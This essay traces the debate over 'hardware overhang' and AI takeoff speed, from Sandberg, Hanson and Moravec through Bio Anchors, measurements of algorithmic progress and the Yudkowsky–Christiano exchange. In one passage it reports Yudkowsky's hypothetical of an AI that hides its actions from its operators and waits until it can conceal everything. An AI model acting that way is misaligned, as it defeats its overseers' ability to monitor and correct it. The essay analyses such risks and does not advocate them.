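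Computing power now seems unlikely to be the last requirement for human brain emulation to be met. *Bad Emulation Advance*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, reported that IBM had simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion connections on a supercomputer, more than a cat's brain has. But a simulation with as many neurons as a cat's brain won't work like one unless the connections and cell models are also right. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes simplified simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, while the largest complete wiring diagram it mentions is that of an adult fruit fly. If human brain emulation is achieved, there will probably already be plenty of hardware to run it on.

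### Why a sudden arrival seemed more dangerous

Sandberg worried most about a breakthrough in which the right insights finally fitted together after decades when AI had achieved little. Most societies would have made no preparations, and there would be little time to make the AIs docile. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) had described the same concern, that an intelligence explosion might be too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise.

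A sudden arrival would also make it more valuable to be first. Suppose one project is a month ahead of its nearest rival. If it can run a single AI at human speed, its lead gives it an extra month of one researcher's work. With a thousand copies, the lead gives it 83 researcher-years, and with a million, 83,000. The rival will have as many copies when it catches up, but the leader may have used the month to improve its copies or to stop the rival. Sandberg expected this advantage to tempt projects to cut corners on safety.

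Miller applied this to governments. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone go slowly and build safe emulations, yet each would do better by taking large risks to win, whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to compete, but he doubted it given China's rate of growth.

Hanson found this reasoning paranoid. He did not see why emulations should lead to a struggle for control any more than other inventions that lower costs, and he thought that people who expect a total war help to bring one about. Human projects leak far more information to one another than humans leaked to chimpanzees, so he expected the leaders to get rich without ruling the world. Shulman replied that he was not ruling out peace. He thought that when a technology might let the winner take everything, people should either rely on treaties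 with inspections or trust the motives of whoever was ahead, and he preferred the treaties.

Hanson's argument about leaks depends on how long they take. A six-month delay gives the leader little advantage if its product is slow and expensive. With a large overhang, however, fast copies of the AI could do centuries of work in that time. Hanson's evidence from farming and industry comes from periods when the leaders had no such reserve, so it is weaker evidence about a late breakthrough than about an early one.

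### Slowing the chips or hurrying the software

People who wanted to reduce the overhang could hold back the hardware or bring the software forward.

Sandberg considered slowing hardware progress. Suppose that computers are ten doublings short of a brain and that the breakthrough comes in 45 years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers match the brain after 15 years, and by the time of the breakthrough they can run about a million copies of a human-level AI. If it doubles every three years, they match the brain after 30 years and can run only 32 copies when the breakthrough comes. Slower hardware progress would therefore make the breakthrough much less sudden, provided that it did not also delay the breakthrough.

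But Sandberg could not think who would want to slow down Moore's law. He also considered preparing institutions in advance, for example by having researchers who recognised the danger and incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology. A late breakthrough would surprise most people almost by definition, though, and hardly anyone will pay for decades of protection against something that does not seem to be coming.

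In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), a paper he was still revising in 2012, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed making it illegal to produce faster computers. He thought nobody could stop people from writing programs, because a small team anywhere might take the last step to AI. Making advanced chips requires huge investments, very pure silicon and extremely complicated machinery, so a government can find the factories. He compared chips to nuclear fuel. A group with enough plutonium can build a bomb fairly easily, but making plutonium is hard, and controls on it have worked reasonably well.

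Berglas had two reasons for urgency. He estimated that understanding speech takes well over 0.01 per cent of the human brain, and desktop computers could already do it almost as well as people. He concluded that a machine ten thousand times as fast should be at least as powerful as the whole brain. He also calculated that the genetic differences that make humans more intelligent than chimpanzees might amount to as little as 0.01 megabytes of data, and inferred that a few clever insights might solve the problem of AI quite suddenly.

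The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a small amount of data can still be very hard to find. The first reason creates a problem for Berglas's own plan. If ten thousand desktops match a brain, a ban on faster chips comes too late, because a large company, or a criminal who has hijacked enough home computers, already has the necessary hardware. Berglas saw this and wanted to go back to processors a thousand times weaker, roughly what desktops had in 1990, and ideally to destroy the existing ones. He thought such machines could run nearly all useful applications except games with elaborate graphics. Matching a brain would then take about ten million of them, which would be hard to hide. He didn't expect the limit to solve the problem permanently, but thought it would give people more time. That included people working on Friendly AI, though he considered their project wishful thinking.

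The alternative was to develop the software sooner. Sandberg thought removing the obstacles to AI directly was probably very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. Emulation seemed more promising because people knew what work it required. More money for scanning and the relevant neuroscience could bring it closer, perhaps early enough that computing was still scarce and the first emulations ran slowly. He also thought an emulation would be easier to make safe than an AI.

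This plan could go wrong if neuroscience advanced too slowly. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, and emulation would arrive with the same overhang that made late AI dangerous. The research might also reveal how the brain thinks and so lead to AI before emulation. Sandberg considered this relatively good news, because the AI would come early and have little spare hardware, but people who feared neuromorphic AI saw the same outcome as a danger.

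Emulation looks less promising in more recent writing. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that investing in emulation before human-level AI arrives is probably not cost-effective. Most of the benefit would come if emulations could greatly reduce the risk and a global moratorium on AI gave them time to mature, and the memo describes both conditions as unlikely.

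### The argument for moving fast

If a late arrival is sudden and an early one gradual, it can seem safer to build AI as soon as possible. The best-known statement of this view is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023 and signed by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is close to what the earlier writers meant by human-level AI. The statement favoured an early arrival followed by slow progress, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang". Slow progress would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

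The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a reply titled *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* It calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and building more AIs as early as possible does not provide that knowledge.

The reply also disputes that an early arrival would be gradual. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might be clever enough to design better algorithms and chips. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there seems to be much room for improvement. The first AI could find a way to run thousands of minds on hardware that had barely run one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*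 similarly concludes that once AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI, better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster. This would undermine Sandberg's claim that Moore's law sets the pace after an early arrival.

Another objection in the reply is that building an AI can take much more computing than running it. In his account of an early arrival, Sandberg assumed that the first AI would use all the capacity of the machine it ran on. But if training requires the largest machine, that machine becomes available to run copies as soon as training ends. Suppose a project trains an AI for 100 days on a computer that does 10^20 operations a second, and the finished AI needs 10^15 operations a second to run. The project can run 100,000 copies the next day, even though it started training as soon as it could.

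The older debate already contained the elements of this objection. Moravec imagined training robots on factory computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own. Those computers could have run a thousand robot minds as soon as the training ended. Simulated evolution is the extreme case. Even on the lowest corrected estimate, it needs a computer that does 10^34 operations per second, which could then run 10^17 human-level minds at 10^17 operations per second each.

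So an early arrival can be sudden too, which seems to be the strongest objection to racing on these grounds. But waiting is not harmless either. If the AI in the example had arrived fifteen years later with the same requirements, its owners could have run 100 million copies for the same money. Waiting is safer only if people use the extra years to learn how to control AI, or if they also restrain the hardware, because otherwise they would face a larger overhang no better prepared.

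Finally, the reply accuses Altman of using the overhang as an excuse, because he went on to build far more computing hardware. Whatever his motives, a race that attracts such investment could enlarge the overhang. Suppose a race brings human-level AI three years sooner. With computing power doubling every 18 months, the overhang would be a quarter of the size. But if the investment also makes the available computing ten times larger, the overhang ends up two and a half times as large as it would have been without the race, and people have three fewer years to prepare.

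## Whether AI improved through faster machines or better methods

In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This was above Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the human brain and came within the period Bostrom had predicted.

Human-level AI did not arrive with it. In a postscript that October, Bostrom wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. In March 2008 he added that interest in the subject had grown somewhat, but he still knew of no major breakthrough.

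### What 2005 settled

A machine as fast as a brain existed, but nobody had a program that would make it think. People who thought AI was held back by a lack of ideas could take this as confirmation. According to Salamon (2011), most AI researchers by then suspected that software was the bottleneck.

But Moravec meant a $1,000 computer of that speed, not a record-breaking one. Bostrom made a similar allowance. His dates were for the best experimental machines in the world, and he thought AI researchers might wait up to another decade for anything as fast. That moves the test to between 2014 and 2018. The personal computer that Legg described in 2009 was three or four doublings short of Moravec's figure, which gives a similar date, around the middle of the 2010s.

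A believer in hardware could also say that 10^14 operations per second was too low. In May 2005 IBM and a Swiss institute started the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in great detail. Bostrom reported that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, nearly a hundred thousand times what Blue Gene/L could do. Moravec had never thought that much detail was necessary. When estimates differ this much, someone can nearly always find one that computers have not yet reached, and then the failure to build human-level AI doesn't count against the hardware argument.

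The events of 2005 refute the crude view that AI appears as soon as any computer is as fast as a brain, which Moravec had already abandoned in his exchange with Hanson. Those events are much weaker evidence about whether Blue Gene/L could have run a human-level AI, because nobody had such a program to test on it.

### Running a mind and training one

Most of the early estimates were about running compute, the computation a brain performs each second. Learning takes computation too, and a newborn's brain, though already very active, still has almost everything to learn.

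Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^23 operations by the age of thirty on Moravec's estimate, and 10^26 on Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 per second. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. The match with Moravec's figure is partly luck, and GPT-3 was well short of human level. Blue Gene/L, running at full speed, would have needed about twelve years to do 10^23 operations. Even if IBM had had GPT-3's complete design and training text in 2005, it would not have finished training the model until about 2017.

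A computer can be fast enough to run a program but far too slow to produce it. Moravec's robot factories relied on this difference, but he left the training out of his forecast.

Bostrom came close to the same point when he complained that backpropagation's training time rose dramatically with the number of neurons. He saw this as a fault in the algorithm and a reason to look for one closer to the brain's. He could also have used it to estimate how much more computing power training would require, roughly as researchers later did.

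Finding a method also takes computing power, since researchers have to run the ideas that fail as well as the ones that work. Nobody in the debate had a good estimate of how much computing power this took in ordinary research, and Blue Gene/L's speed doesn't help to estimate it.

### What chess and other programs showed

Shulman and Sandberg spent a good part of their 2010 talk on whether better hardware had improved AI programs. *Why early singularities are softer* reports that they found the link fairly weak in many domains. Hardware had allowed some amazing improvements in chess, text processing, computer vision and the evolution of new algorithms, and it let programs use larger datasets. It also helped indirectly, because the spread of computers led more clever people to study computer science. Still, better software often seemed to bring larger improvements.

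*Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a stronger claim made that year by the American president's science advisers, that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" the gains from faster processors. Such claims may overstate typical progress, because people who want to show how fast algorithms improve naturally pick problems on which they improved fast.

Chess allows a fairer comparison, since a program can play against itself on a slower machine. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for MIRI, collected the results. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64 per cent. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other that differed only in speed. Searching one level of moves deeper added about 200 points, up to a rating of 2,000,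 and less after that. A program needs to be about six times as fast to search one level deeper, so doubling its speed added a little under 80 points.

Later estimates were lower. Posters on chess forums estimated that doubling processor speed added 60 points. When a Swedish rating list moved to better computers in 2008, its programs gained 120 points on average, but most of that came from extra processors and a better operating system, and Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to a doubling of speed. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained each year by the forum estimate, and at most 15 by the Swedish figures. Grace concluded that the evidence was very noisy but consistent with hardware providing about half the progress. Software certainly provided some, since a 2006 version of the program Rybka was about 200 points weaker than a later version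 on equivalent hardware.

The other domains gave similar or vaguer answers:

| Domain | Improvement | Share due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year in recent contests | No estimate |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year for 40 years | About half |
| Go | One handicap stone a year for 30 years | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew 5.5 digits a year for 20 years | Unclear; computing power grew ten-thousandfold |
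| Physics simulations | Large, in selected cases | About half |
| Planning problems with whole-number answers | Some programs doubled in speed each year | None; Grace's figure is for modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking yearly gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

Grace estimated that, overall, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement. The physics and planning examples had attracted attention because they improved quickly, so the true average may be lower. Grace also warned that easily measured qualities tend to improve faster than vaguer ones that people may care about more, and general intelligence is one of the vaguest. The numbers were least informative for machine learning, the domain that turned out to matter most. AI Impacts noted in 2017 that progress in machine learning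 had sped up since the report.

On one of Grace's two measures, nearly all the random puzzles that programs could already solve in under a second took longer in the next contest, while the slowest puzzles became much quicker to solve. The second measure did not show this pattern. But if new methods help mainly with big problems, a method's value depends on the size of the computer running it.

### Whether hardware brings the methods with it

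Algorithms improve at roughly the same rate as hardware, which is odd because chip factories and programmers do very different work and have no obvious reason to keep pace with each other. When MIRI announced *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, it mentioned that Hanson had seen an early draft and had already discussed one of its findings. Hanson suggested that hardware growth might itself be driving the gains in algorithms.

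Faster computers could lead to better methods in several ways. They let researchers test more ideas in a year. They make it worthwhile to look for methods that would have been useless before, as Legg argued about algorithms that can use large amounts of data. And people may already know a method that becomes the best one only when problems get large enough.

Grace estimated software progress by subtracting hardware's apparent contribution from total progress. This method cannot detect the dependence of software progress on hardware that Hanson had in mind. If programmers found half of their improvements only because they had faster machines, those improvements would still count as software progress.

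### An old method on new machines

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals in an annual contest to label photographs. Its designers at the University of Toronto trained it with backpropagation, a method that was already decades old. They used more than a million labelled photographs and graphics chips made for computer games.

Training time had put Bostrom off backpropagation, but faster computers had now made it practical. Some of what looked like a shortage of ideas in the 1990s was therefore a shortage of computers fast enough to show which existing ideas were good. This is strong but incomplete support for Moravec's side, since AlexNet also used newer techniques that made large networks easier to train, and it learned from photographs that other people had spent years collecting and labelling.

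Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, a newer network could match AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, hardware would have improved about elevenfold over the same period, so methods improved more than that on this task.

But budgets for AI computing also grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for notable AI systems grew about 4.1-fold a year, or almost 20,000-fold over seven years. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that growth, and most of the rest had to come from larger budgets and longer training runs. Moravec had assumed that nobody would pay to go faster. Funders did pay once neural networks started to work, and the computing power that AI projects used far exceeded the levels on the graph he had used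 to date human-level AI.

### Cotra's brain-based forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, revived the comparison with the brain in a report usually called Bio Anchors. Unlike Moravec, Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a human-level system, and made several guesses at the amount. Some started from the computing a brain does and the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn, and another counted all the computing in the evolution of animal brains. Cotra averaged the guesses, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve. The median forecast was in the 2050s.

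By 2026 that forecast looked about twenty years too late. In a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the error using figures from the analyst John Crox. Cotra had expected the effective computing available for training, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to more than fifty-thousandfold.

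Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3 times. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall, and an underestimate of physical computing accounts for the rest. With the corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives an arrival date of 2030.

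Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the AlexNet comparison, which implies an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this estimate, arguing that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores. Alexander thinks she should have raised it instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the easy savings, while plenty remained on the hardest tasks.

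He regards the forecast as a partial success for the brain-based approach, because progress since 2020 had come from more computing power and had stayed smooth enough to measure. But Cotra's largest error was in her guess at how quickly better methods would reduce the computing required, which Moravec's critics had said nobody could calculate. Someone using her method with a better guess would have made a good forecast, but could not have known in 2020 that the guess was better.

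A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found another problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about how good AI algorithms were in 2020, which the model needed.

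### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers usually measure improvement in methods by how much less training compute a system needs to reach the same ability. One well-known study found a 22,000-fold improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a figure of about sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later article from the group, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a possible range of twofold to fiftyfold.

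The range is wide because the data are poor. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that rate for a year would imply an implausible 240-million-fold improvement in training efficiency.

Like Grace, most researchers credit algorithms with any progress that computing cannot explain. This assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing on every machine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this assumption wrong, because most improvements have favoured large systems. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping until there is enough computing to use them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the sixfold estimate, also acknowledges that if better software makes ability rise faster with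 each increase in computing, the same software helps more when more computing is available.

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues removed later improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing. Together with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, they reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

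Then they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of computing used in 2023 gives a 3,360-fold saving from all the improvements they considered. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between a larger network and more training text account for 88 per cent of that saving on a logarithmic scale, and both save more on larger systems.

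On small machines, by contrast, the total saving could be only about 20-fold with 10^16 operations of training. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law provides in a decade.

These figures show why people can't agree on how much credit hardware deserves. The table gives the computing that the oldest methods would need to match each combination:

| | Training with 10^16 operations | Training with 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
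|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Methods of 2023 | 2 × 10^17 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

The full improvement, from the top left to the bottom right, is between nine and ten factors of ten. If the bigger budget is counted first, it contributes about six of them, and the new methods contribute three and a half, or 37 per cent. If the new methods are counted first, they contribute 1.3, or 13 per cent, and the bigger budget contributes the rest. Both calculations are correct. When a method becomes more valuable on a larger machine, part of the gain comes from combining the two, and arithmetic can't divide that part between them.

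Blue Gene/L, the best computer of 2005, could do about 7 × 10^20 operations in a month. By an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Transformers already reduce the computing needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at 10^19 operations. It was therefore possible in 2005 to show that the Transformer was a much better method, but nobody thought of the Transformer until 2017. A typical AI researcher in 2005 had far less computing power, and on a small machine the idea would have seemed much less impressive.

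The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. A small error in the slope becomes a large error over that range. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on training large LSTMs, so more effort to improve them might narrow the gap.

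### How much of the progress was data

Apart from Hanson and Legg, people in the old dispute had said little about data and argued mostly about chips and algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models with combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10^19 operations, using the newer text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, compared with a 3.7-fold increase for the newer designs.

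They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, but their own figures suggest some overlap. Independent gains of 12 and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44-fold, but moving from the oldest design and text to the newest gave an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. They also doubt that the result holds for the largest models. A small network has limited capacity and does better on carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from nearly everything. They think the newer designs mattered mainly by keeping large training runs from failing, which a test on small models can't show.

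Better training data comes partly from ingenuity and partly from computing, since programs now do much of the filtering and some of the writing. One technique, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of the model it imitated, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers usually don't count the computing used to train the larger model, which makes its contribution look like an improvement in method.

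### What the falling price adds

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than one would expect from the training figures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months.

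They put this at six times the rate at which computing gets cheaper. If the rates are compared on a logarithmic scale, this means the cost of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year, close to Moore's law, and everything else combined contributes a more than eightfold improvement a year.

Better methods don't account for all of that. Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay, and found that the price of a given ability falls fastest just after a company first offers it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by less than fivefold a year. They suggest that the first company can charge extra until competitors catch up. One of their readers pointed out that investors were also covering large losses, so some of the low prices may be subsidized. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, and attributes it to a combination of economic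 forces, hardware and algorithms.

These prices also mostly reflect the compute used to run a model. A company can spend more on training a small model so that it is cheap to run, and customers will pay less even if the company has discovered nothing new.

Google DeepMind's accounts of its own progress show how hard it is to separate the causes, even from inside a company. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, the company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and to investment in its organization, and reported no significant speed-up from using AI in its research. At the end of November, DeepTech's Chinese article *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026) reported that DeepMind's new chief credited recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

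The two explanations may not conflict. AI programs that do AI research need computers to run on, so a company with more chips can run more of these programs to look for better methods. To the extent that this works, more computing power leads directly to new ideas, and the old question of which one AI progress depended on becomes less meaningful.

### What would separate the two causes

The cleanest experiment would fill in the table above with real training runs, using old methods on large budgets and new methods on small ones. Runs with new methods on small budgets are affordable. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about the same amount of training compute and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies that methods improved two- to fivefold a year. But if OpenAI trained the newer model partly on the output of larger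 ones, some of the improvement came from the computing power used for those larger models.

Hardly anyone will pay to train an LSTM on the budget of a leading modern model, because it would be very expensive and produce a worse model. Until someone does, the size of the Transformer's advantage on large budgets will remain an extrapolation.

Testing Hanson's suggestion would require holding researchers' computers fixed and seeing whether the researchers kept finding better methods at the same rate. Neither experiment would do this, because both start with methods that people have already found. The three decades when AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS come fairly close to such a test. Chess programs ran on better machines during those decades and improved steadily, while most of AI seemed to stall, which supports Moravec's view. But nobody measured progress in the rest of AI as carefully as in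 chess, and chess programs are easier to improve because the game has exact rules.

Some recent evidence counts against the hardware view. Epoch AI observes that AI systems improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But companies were also using computers to test their ideas, which weakens this evidence. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good on small models but not on large ones, so a laboratory may need a great deal of computing to find out which of its ideas work.

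A better test would be a laboratory whose computing power for both research and training stopped growing for several years, and which did not copy methods from rivals with larger computers. If it kept finding new methods as fast as before, the ideas would not depend much on hardware. If it slowed down, Hanson would probably be right.

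## Whether the missing insight was one large step or many small ones

Sandberg's scenario, in which human-level AI arrives late and suddenly, depends on AI getting much better all at once. If AI improves through thousands of small discoveries, people can use each one as it appears, and the last will make little difference. If most of the improvement comes from a few discoveries, a program that looked useless one year could outperform its designers the next, running on spare hardware that had built up over years. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated which was more likely, first on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in 2011.

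### Cities and chimpanzees

Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few people have been so far ahead in so promising a technology, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

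In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to New York, where the land was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there. Nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities, build a far better New York in the desert and get everyone to move. A city works because people have got many details right, and he expected minds to improve in the same gradual way.

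Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their ancestors separated only about five million years ago, and their brains have almost the same areas in different proportions. Evolution had no time to add much complicated machinery, so he argued that a fairly small change in design must have made an enormous difference in ability. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90 per cent of the digits right does not partly connect the call.

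Hanson attributed the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Language let people pass on discoveries and add to them, so humans could pull ahead without a big improvement in their brains. Because this brings little benefit until enough people are doing it, his explanation still includes a threshold. But an AI may not have to cross it, because a program that learns from human writing already has access to human culture.

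They also disagreed about Cyc, the hand-built database of common-sense facts. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, believed that lack of knowledge was the main obstacle to AI, because the more a program knows, the faster it can learn. Hanson admired the project and thought any serious AI effort would want to import its contents. Yudkowsky suggested testing what a program could still do after every English word in it was replaced with a random string of letters. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc could do almost nothing. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

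In June 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky thought AI probably needed about ten more insights as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Later he said that one or two might be enough for one project to overtake everybody else. Hanson replied that most of the value in innovation comes from small improvements, and that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. The debate mainly made people less sure, with support falling from 45 votes to 32 for Yudkowsky's side and from 40 to 33 for Hanson's.

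Part of the disagreement was about words. Yudkowsky used "architecture" for the design of a mind and Hanson used "content" for what it knows, but Hanson said he would count a better architecture as content if it consisted of a million little pieces.

### Language models as a test

A language model starts as a fairly short program and learns nearly everything else from text. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the ability to learn matters more than a stock of facts, and that people could not simply type the facts into a computer. In the 2011 debate he described an AI that would absorb existing knowledge from the internet. But he expected the first working AI to run on something like a 2 GHz processor and to come from a project that borrowed little from its rivals. The leading language models instead needed some of the world's largest computers and trillions of words that other people had written.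 Hanson had argued that a machine in a basement would lack this accumulated work by others.

The Transformer is probably the best recent candidate for a deep insight. Gundlach and colleagues found that it and a better rule for dividing up training compute produced most of the savings they measured at large scale. This counts against Hanson's 2011 claim that new architectures deserved little credit. But nothing dramatic happened in the month after the Transformer was published in 2017. Its advantage grew over the following years as companies trained larger models.

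A big idea can have a gradual effect if people need time and money to use it. The overhang argument requires a sudden jump in ability, and counting insights does not show whether there will be one.

Up to December 2026, AI improved steeply but fairly continuously. Companies that had worked separately often released models of similar ability within months of each other, and no small project suddenly overtook them with a secret method. Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about the pace of change, while Yudkowsky was closer about how simple the program could be.

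### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, a scenario that seemed less relevant once machine learning had moved ahead of brain scanning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop ways to train AI systems from human feedback, as taking over the defence of gradual progress. Christiano's 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, is about how quickly the world would go from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) record Yudkowsky's objections to nearly every section of the essay, followed by a conversation between the two.

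Christiano argues in the essay that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another project could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker one that transformed the world, and made enormous profits. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 per cent or so.

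Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers do try to make AI useful. If general intelligence is very valuable, they will build it into their systems as early as they can, even if the first versions are slow and expensive.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the effect of an AI with all 20. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in how well Go programs played. An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly while its abilities improved smoothly. If it could hide only 95 per cent of what it did from its operators, it would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

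He also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny increase in how many new neutrons each one produces can make the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that explodes. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, fewer than one in 20,000 is left after 10,000 rounds. At 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

The arithmetic is correct, but how sudden the change looks depends on how long each round takes. In a nuclear pile, a round takes a fraction of a second. If a round of AI research took a month, 10,000 of them would take more than 800 years, so a project that had only just crossed the threshold would not look explosive. A sudden change would require very short rounds or a large gain from each.

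Elsewhere in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, and that this pattern becomes more reliable as more people search a field. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise concludes that large jumps in technology are rare. This argument is stronger now than in 2008, when few people were looking for general AI and a small group might have found something everybody else had missed.

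Christiano's economic test remains open, because the world economy has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one. Ordinary growth does not refute Yudkowsky, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep growth at about 5 per cent a year until an AI ended the world.

Gradual progress can also be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every millimetre of the slope is close in height to the next. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

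### Whether late AI could arrive smoothly

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg remarked that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity. Hanson had come close to doing so, since he thought Cyc gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon and expected general ability to accumulate through many modest innovations.

One can argue that human-level AI would arrive late but smoothly if partial systems are useful. Companies that could sell AI with limited abilities would buy computers to run it and add each improvement to their products as soon as they could, so little hardware would sit idle before human-level AI arrived.

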